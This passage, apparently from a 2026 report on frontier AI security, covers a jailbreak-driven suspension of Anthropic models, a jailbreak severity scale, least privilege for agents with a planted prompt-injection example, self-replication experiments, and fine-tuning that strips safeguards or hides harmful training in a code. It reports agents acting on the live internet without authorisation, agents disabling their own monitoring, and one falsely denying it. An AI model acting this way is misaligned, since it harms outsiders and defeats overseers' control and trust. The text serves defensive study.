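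Anthropic's two deployments separated vetted security organisations from everyone else, but not Americans from foreigners, which the company could not reliably do in real time. A nationality check at login would not have covered every request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that requests also reach models through companies' internal tools, autonomous agents and other software that calls the API. Anthropic may then see only the customer's key. If one foreign analyst at an American bank had typed a question into an internal assistant that ran on Fable, Anthropic could have been in breach. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone.

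### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails between Fable and the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. In Sacks's account, Amodei refused, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks argued that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

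Anthropic's own warning that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards strengthens this argument. If so, Fable's safeguards were all that kept hundreds of millions of users from a dangerous capability, and officials had reason to act quickly on a credible report that those safeguards had failed. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the order.

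Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic controlled access. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which could have let the group distil the model. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

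Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive on its own terms: officials who think a jailbreak may expose sensitive capabilities to foreigners can stop access first and judge the technical merits later. The shutdown was reversible, but while it lasted it also took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws.

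Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models whenever one is found would stop all new releases. It planned instead to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to catch successful ones through monitoring. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

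Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done for Amazon. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong interest in a favourable result, but many outside specialists took a similar view. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that several other models could do similar code reviews.

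The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable, not what the same technique might have produced on harder code, where a Mythos-class model can find flaws that others miss. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Moussouris's description is consistent with that, since the technique did not unlock Mythos's ability to chain flaws into complete attacks. She also thought the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need it to repair code and test the repairs.

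Lawyers criticised the procedure, whatever they thought of the jailbreak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) objected that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and that nobody could tell why it had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected retaliation because the company was already in court with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Sacks denied any link to those disputes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models might face similar restrictions.

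Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreign nationals of every country. The essay also argues that using a hosted model may not be an export, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, but according to the essay, existing regulations offer little support for this. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

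Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. He was less sure that this could justify a ban on all foreign access, which would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law might not cover it. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process for switching models off.

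The executive order states only that its section on new models creates no power to require licences. That did not settle the licensing question, because the Commerce Department was relying on export law. The result was still close to licensing in practice. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

### How the models came back

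Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, so the version with fewer safeguards came back before Fable, which had more. This may be because the government could vet a short list of named American organisations, while Fable's users were largely unidentified members of the public.

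Lutnick rescinded the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. It does so in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

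The 99% figure applies to one technique and does not predict how well the classifier would do against others. The improvement also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, because the technique looked like routine coding. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was. In the example service above, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would block another 10,000 harmless requests a day.

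### Scoring a jailbreak

In June the two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score combines four things:

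- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow technique had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy and well known the technique is.

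Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale measures marginal risk, meaning what a jailbreak adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

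On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably also score CJS-0, because weaker models matched all of it. The administration would have rejected that score, since it thought the bypass unlocked something no other model offered. The scale helps locate this disagreement but cannot resolve it, because someone still has to choose the comparison models and decide whether to score only what testers have demonstrated or also what the technique might unlock. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in both choices.

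CNAS proposes that the government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and test it on models from across the industry. They would judge how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the unlocked content is and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. They would also judge its depth, meaning whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's long task. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, although a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long agent task can give an attacker much more than one that yields a single answer. Under CNAS's proposal, responses would range from a patch to cutting off public access, depending on the risk.

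### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic spent the following months reducing false alarms. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which had blocked almost every biology question at launch, and biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and help with clinical questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

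According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the next version's cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from Anthropic now allowing the public model to look for software flaws, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers became. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models. By allowing the public model to look for flaws, Anthropic gave the public much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get in June.

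Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2* states that flagged cybersecurity requests in most applications go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 81.3%. Jailbreaking Fable 5.2 for this kind of work might give only a modest advantage over jailbreaking Opus 5.5, so the safeguards on the cheaper Opus 5.5 matter nearly as much.

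Monitoring has also changed, although Anthropic still stores data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default. A system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will let business customers store the data on their own infrastructure, where automated monitoring will check it. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. If one of their users finds a jailbreak during that time, Anthropic will have less evidence to work out what happened.

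The Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards while the model's weights stayed under Anthropic's control, so guarding the weights more closely would not have stopped them. A few lines of jailbreak text can unlock the same capability in another deployment, and each use reaches the developer as a request from an ordinary account.

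## Limiting what agents and running copies can pass on

A request from an approved account may come from a program, which may have received its task from another program. An agent working for one vetted user can start helper agents, give them logins and leave notes for later runs. The developer checks the user at the top of this chain, but what the agents further down can do depends mostly on how the user's organisation has set them up.

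### What an agent has besides its weights

Two agents can run on the same weights and differ greatly in *effective capability*, meaning what each can do in its current set-up. A model that knows how to write an exploit cannot test one without a tool that runs programs. Credentials, such as passwords and API keys, determine which systems the tools can reach, so a code editor that is harmless on a practice copy of a bank's software could do serious damage on the live version. An agent with memory, stored in files or a database that it reads at the start of each task, can avoid solving the same problem twice. Running more copies of an agent allows more things to be tried at once.

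According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI staff raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by spending two weeks improving its instructions, tools and scaffold, with no change to the weights. AISI's best scaffold also needed about 13% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. At that success rate, a token budget that covered one attempt with the unoptimised scaffold would cover seven with the best one. A budget that seems strict when an organisation sets it can therefore become loose as scaffolds improve.

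### How one agent equips another

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Palisade in which one agent delegated work to another. The first agent broke into a test machine, found a login there, and started a second agent in the background. It gave the second agent the login and an instruction to install a copy of the model. The second agent could then control the machine without having found a flaw itself. The researchers split the work because a model can only handle a limited amount of text at once, and the second agent started with that space empty.

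A helper can also use its parent's access indirectly. For example, a helper without access to email can return a report that tells its parent to send a message, and the parent may do so because it treats the helper as trustworthy. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which every agent tested was vulnerable to attacks that exploit trust between agents. In the same research, 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the agent reads. These figures don't measure how often attacks succeed.

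Shared credentials can spread access without any such trick. If five agents use one login, each has every permission attached to it. If one of them saves the password in a shared folder, any agent that can read the folder gets the same permissions, including agents that start months later.

Agents also pass on skills through stored instructions and shared memory. One agent can work out a difficult procedure and save it for others to follow. Organisations want this for ordinary work, but an attacker can plant an entry that agents will act on later, which Chhabra and colleagues call *memory poisoning*. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a malicious prompt copied itself between AI applications through the stored text they retrieved. The prompt spread without any transfer of model weights, and deleting the first message would not have removed the later copies.

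### Least privilege

*Least privilege* is a long-standing rule in computer security that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts.

Suppose a parent agent maintains a company's software and is allowed to read code, write code and send email. It starts a helper to list every place where the program uses an outdated function. The helper only needs to read code. In one of the files it reads, an attacker has planted instructions for any AI agent to weaken the login page and email the customer database settings to an outside address.

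| What the helper might do | If it inherits every permission | If it may only read code |
|---|---|---|
| List the outdated functions | Yes | Yes |
| Weaken the login page | Yes | No |
| Email the settings to the attacker | Yes | No |
| Read a password left in the code | Yes | Yes, unless someone has removed it or blocked that file |
| Return a false report, or pass the planted text to its parent | Yes | Yes |

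The helper with every permission may still ignore the planted text. If it has only read access, the outcome doesn't depend on whether it ignores the text, provided the restriction is enforced outside the model, so the mail server has to reject the helper's login. A line in the helper's prompt telling it not to send email is only another instruction, and the helper might follow the planted text instead.

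The last row of the table shows a remaining weakness, because the parent can still write code and send email. The parent should treat the helper's report as information to check, not as orders. The company could also require a person to approve any email to an outside address.

Each helper that inherits the parent's permissions also adds risk. If a parent that can send email starts ten helpers with all its permissions, eleven agents can send email, and an attacker has eleven chances to find one that follows planted instructions.

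Least privilege is harder to apply when nobody knows in advance what a task will need. A helper agent sent to repair a fault may have to read one system, change another and restart a third. If its permissions are too narrow, it stops and waits, and staff who tire of the interruptions tend to grant broad access. Finer permissions that software can grant and withdraw automatically would reduce this problem. More than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all areas of AI security, after a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of incident reports. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

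### Limits on copies, money and logins

A limit on how many helpers each agent may start does not limit the total number of helpers. If every agent may start five, three generations produce 155 helpers without any agent exceeding its limit. The cap has to cover the first agent's helpers, their helpers, and so on. Helpers should also draw on their parent's budget. If a parent with $100 can give each of ten helpers a separate $100, it effectively has a budget of $1,100.

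If each agent has its own identity, a company can revoke one agent's access without stopping the rest. The identity also records the agent's parent and the person responsible for it. If all the agents share a login and one of them starts sending strange emails, the logs show a single user, and the only quick remedy is to lock out every agent.

Credentials for agents also need to expire much sooner than those for people. In Air and colleagues' experiment, an agent took 30 to 60 minutes to install a copy of a model on a new machine. Even a key that expires after seven days, as in Anthropic's Defense Access tier, would leave time for at least 168 such installations in a row. A credential for a one-hour task could expire after an hour. Expiry cannot recover data the agent has already copied, and it achieves little if the agent can renew its own login.

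An organisation can require approval before a new agent starts. A person who has to approve hundreds of agents a day will soon stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to save approval for unusual cases, such as an agent that would run on a new machine or receive a login its parent agent was not meant to share.

Finally, the organisation can keep a register of running agents that lists each one's identity, parent, owner, permissions and end time. After an incident, staff can use it to find all the descendants of a faulty agent. But the register will not include an agent that somebody starts outside the normal system, so staff also need to compare the register with cloud bills and network records. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors (GPUs), new model servers and network scanning as signs of a model copying itself, though the first three are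 also routine at any company that works with AI.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions

Organisations that study these risks have also had trouble containing agents. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given agents a cybersecurity challenge and run it 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree when tested* that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

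AISI deliberately made the test permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so the rate of about 8% does not apply to commercial products. The agents could reach outsiders over the internet but were not authorized to act against them. Restricting the connection to the addresses the challenge needed would have enforced that limit, but it would also have made the test less realistic, since attackers' agents can use the whole internet.

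OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation.

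Published cases can't be used to calculate how often incidents occur, because they leave out the agents that ran without trouble and the incidents nobody noticed. The two October cases are still relevant to setting permissions. An agent's login should not allow it to change its own monitoring, however it interprets its instructions. Investigators also need logs that the agent cannot edit, because its account of what it did may be false.

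### Self-replication in four steps

All these limits assume that the organisation controls the computers on which its agents run. An agent that can copy its model to other machines could escape them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its weights, application code and the software it needs to run. This takes four steps:

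1. **Obtaining the weights.** An agent built on an open-weight model can download them. One built on a hosted model would have to take them from the developer's servers.
2. **Obtaining computing power.** The agent has to rent a machine, which takes money and often an identity check, or break into one.
3. **Starting a copy.** It has to transfer the files, install the right software and get the model to respond.
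4. **Keeping the copy running.** The copy has to survive restarts, unpaid bills and people trying to remove it.

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from AISI, tests these steps separately with 20 groups of tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

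An agent can score well on each separate step and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI also warned that its tasks were simplified and judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

### The tests of 2026

Air and colleagues tested every step of the sequence except keeping the copy running. They put an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break in, find a login and install a working model with its agent software. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

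| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open weights) | – | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | – | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

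Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents installed the open Qwen model instead, because their own weights were on their developers' servers. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could install another developer's model on a machine it had broken into.

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B each produced a copy in a third of the runs they attempted, but GPT-5.4 refused more often, so its success rate across all runs was 15%, compared with 27% for Qwen. The refusals were inconsistent, so someone who kept trying would eventually get past many of them.

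The larger Qwen model had its highest failure rate at the handover to a helper. It gained full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs it did not refuse, but a helper started work in only 15 of those, and nine ended with a working copy. After the handover, runs typically failed because the agent ran out of space for text or a file transfer timed out. Better scaffolding could fix both problems without changing the weights.

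The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. Starting from saved versions of the successful copies, and excluding refusals, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second machine and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working and could have continued.

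These models needed data-centre GPUs. Anthropic looked at whether a model could spread without them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) studied cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. A small model with 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed for replication, but made mistakes when combining them. The more capable GLM-5.2 and models stronger than it completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

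*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives more detail from the Anthropic study. In one test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials. The devices had a debugging connection that required no password, so Anthropic treated the result as an upper bound. In another test, the team linked 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, to run a 26-billion-parameter model. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write.

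### From a test network to lasting spread

A self-replicating model spreads only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. A model with a low success rate per attempt can still spread if its copies have time to keep trying. At the 9% success rate that the larger Qwen model achieved on the second machine, a copy would need about 11 attempts to produce one successor, which would take less than half a day if each attempt took an hour. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, though a model running on a company's GPUs might be easier to notice than an ordinary intruder.

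Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to a copy spreading in the real world. In their tests, they told each agent which machine to attack, left a login where the agent could find it, and installed none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally have. A copy in the real world would have to find its own targets, and few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. The larger Qwen model also needs about 119 gigabytes for its weights.

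Household devices are far more numerous, but slow. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of copies on such devices to take days to double, and point out that there would be no central place to shut it down. If the population doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month, as long as nobody removed any copies and vulnerable devices did not run out. According to Saxton, Anthropic's researchers concluded that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

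Making more copies of a model does not improve it. Hintze (2026) found in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that small language models can in principle evolve when they reproduce with changes and the better versions survive. Teaching a new model from scratch is still too difficult and expensive for a large model, so a large model spreading today would have to copy its existing weights.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that Air and colleagues told the models in their experiment to replicate and supplied the tools. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. That study measured whether models attempt replication,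 so its result is weak evidence of whether they could sustain it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI has moved autonomous replication to a research category that does not hold up releases.

A person could also release a self-replicating agent on purpose. They would choose its permissions, so least privilege, spending caps and registers on the launching side would do nothing. The smaller Qwen models run on a single GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and the agent software is free. The owners of the target machines would have to stop the spread by fixing security flaws, putting passwords on debugging connections and keeping stored logins where the agent can't reach them.

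## How fine-tuning removes safeguards and adds capabilities

In Air and colleagues' experiment, the larger Qwen model often refused to copy itself. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove such refusals by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a model better at a harmful task. These two effects are easy to confuse because either one raises the model's score on a test of harmful requests.

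### Three effects of fine-tuning

If a model refuses to explain how a particular software attack works but explains it correctly after fine-tuning, the training may have *removed a refusal*, letting the model give an answer it was already able to give. It may have *brought out knowledge* that was in the weights but hard to reach, perhaps because the developer had tried to erase it. Or it may have *taught the model something new*.

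Removing refusals takes the least data, skill and money. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which the model followed nearly any harmful instruction. Small sets of harmful examples also worked on Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. Training on 10 examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and only taught the model to put obedience first, worked too. Standard datasets for making models more helpful also weakened refusals, but less. A school that fine-tuned a model as a tutor could therefore damage the model's safeguards without noticing.

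Developers use thousands or millions of examples to train a model's safety behaviour, but that training leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites research that describes safety training as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain. To remove the wrapper, an attacker has to change one general behaviour, whether the model answers or refuses. A few examples of compliance carry over to requests on other subjects. Facts do not carry over in this way, so ten documents about one virus teach a model little about another.

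Safeguards are no harder to remove from larger models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, scored models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83 under the same type of attack. Many people don't need to do the training themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that someone has already fine-tuned to disable the safeguards.

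Fine-tuning can also restore erased knowledge with little effort. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, could suppress knowledge related to biological threats. The protection quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on general text unrelated to biology. That text could not have taught the model the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

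To teach a model something new, an attacker needs data that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for WMDP, a collection of documents and test questions used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Teaching practical skills may take more resources. When OpenAI studied how far an attacker could improve one of its open-weight models, it assumed the attacker had a computing budget in the millions of dollars and a team that could run advanced training.

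| Effect | Data | Skill | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Ten to a hundred examples | Basic use of fine-tuning tools, or none if someone has shared a modified model | Under $0.20 on a hosted service in 2023 |
| Bringing out knowledge | A small set on the subject, or sometimes unrelated text | Enough to choose good training settings | Often a few dozen to a few hundred training steps |
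| Teaching something new | A large specialist collection, or many tasks with checkable answers | Subject experts and machine-learning engineers | Many thousands of steps, up to millions of dollars for complex skills |

A training step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.

### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

To fine-tune a hosted model, a customer uploads examples and the developer does the training. The customer can use the finished model but never receives the weights. The developer can screen the examples before training, test the new model before the customer uses it, and filter requests and answers afterwards. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights faces none of these checks and can delete any filter that came with the model.

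Qi and colleagues' obedience examples showed early on that screening the data is not enough. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) collected eight published attacks in which each training example looks harmless by itself. Some of these attacks teach the model a code, and it gives harmful answers only to requests in that code, so a standard safety test in plain English finds little wrong. Egler and colleagues ran the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and all eight got past the existing checks.

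They then built an auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 that inspects a fine-tuning job before the customer can use the resulting model. The agent reads the training data, queries both the original and the fine-tuned model, runs safety tests and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. In one case it worked out a code from the training examples and used it to ask both models a harmful question. Only the fine-tuned model understood the question, and the agent decoded its answer.

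With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless jobs. With access to the models but not the training data, it caught 1.4%. The small harmless set makes the 56.2% less certain. It consisted of five models audited 20 times each, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one wrong audit in 100. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the same auditor caught only 6.2%.

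Even a detector this weak could be useful, because a service handles far fewer fine-tuning jobs than requests. If a developer received 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, the auditor would catch five or six of those and flag about 100 harmless ones. Staff could investigate every flagged job, but they could not investigate the 100,000 false alarms a day in the earlier request classifier example. An attacker who can open several accounts would still expect to get a job through within a few tries.

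In March 2026 Casper and colleagues still listed the reliable detection of disguised training data as an open problem. Developers can still withdraw a hosted model, including every version customers made from it. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), an article on a small technology site, reported that OpenAI's October retirements would end the fine-tuned versions too, and that the retraining period would close on 6 January. Although honest customers lose work this way, withdrawal also removes harmful versions that escaped the checks.

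### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI could not rely on withdrawing gpt-oss after publishing its weights in August 2025, so before the release it tried to do what a capable attacker would do afterwards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

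They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training reinforces the attempts that score well. They ran it in three forms:

- **Refusals:** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests.
- **Biology:** They trained the model to use a web browser and gave it biology questions, expert data and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. They included the refusal training here as well.
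- **Cybersecurity:** They gave the model a computer terminal, a browser and 264 hacking challenges from competitions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" capability level in its safety policy. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and also compared the results with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

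| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge about biological threats | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
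| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Removing refusals can look like a gain in knowledge. On the test with long written answers, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused, and after fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had built training data to address that weakness.

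In cybersecurity the training achieved very little. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as mismanaging its time or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions and choosing the best of several attempts, but gained no more than four percentage points.

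OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase the biological capability that was publicly available. They wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release, along with other evidence about threats and safeguards.

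The study may have underestimated the worst case because the training sets were small, the agent tools were basic, and the team did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. However, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models to be dangerous, so gpt-oss may have added even less beyond those models than the table shows.

They also warned against judging each release only by what it adds. If each new open model is slightly more capable than the last, models can become dangerous without any single release looking important. The cybersecurity result is already out of date because it depended on gpt-oss being a weak agent. By 2026, open-weight Qwen models could break into Air and colleagues' test machines and install copies of themselves. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose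 developer had reported running fine-tuning attacks on it before release.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can try to make the weights themselves resist harmful fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which rehearses attacks during training. The aim is a model that is useful now and would still perform badly on harmful tasks after someone had fine-tuned it for them. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that solve

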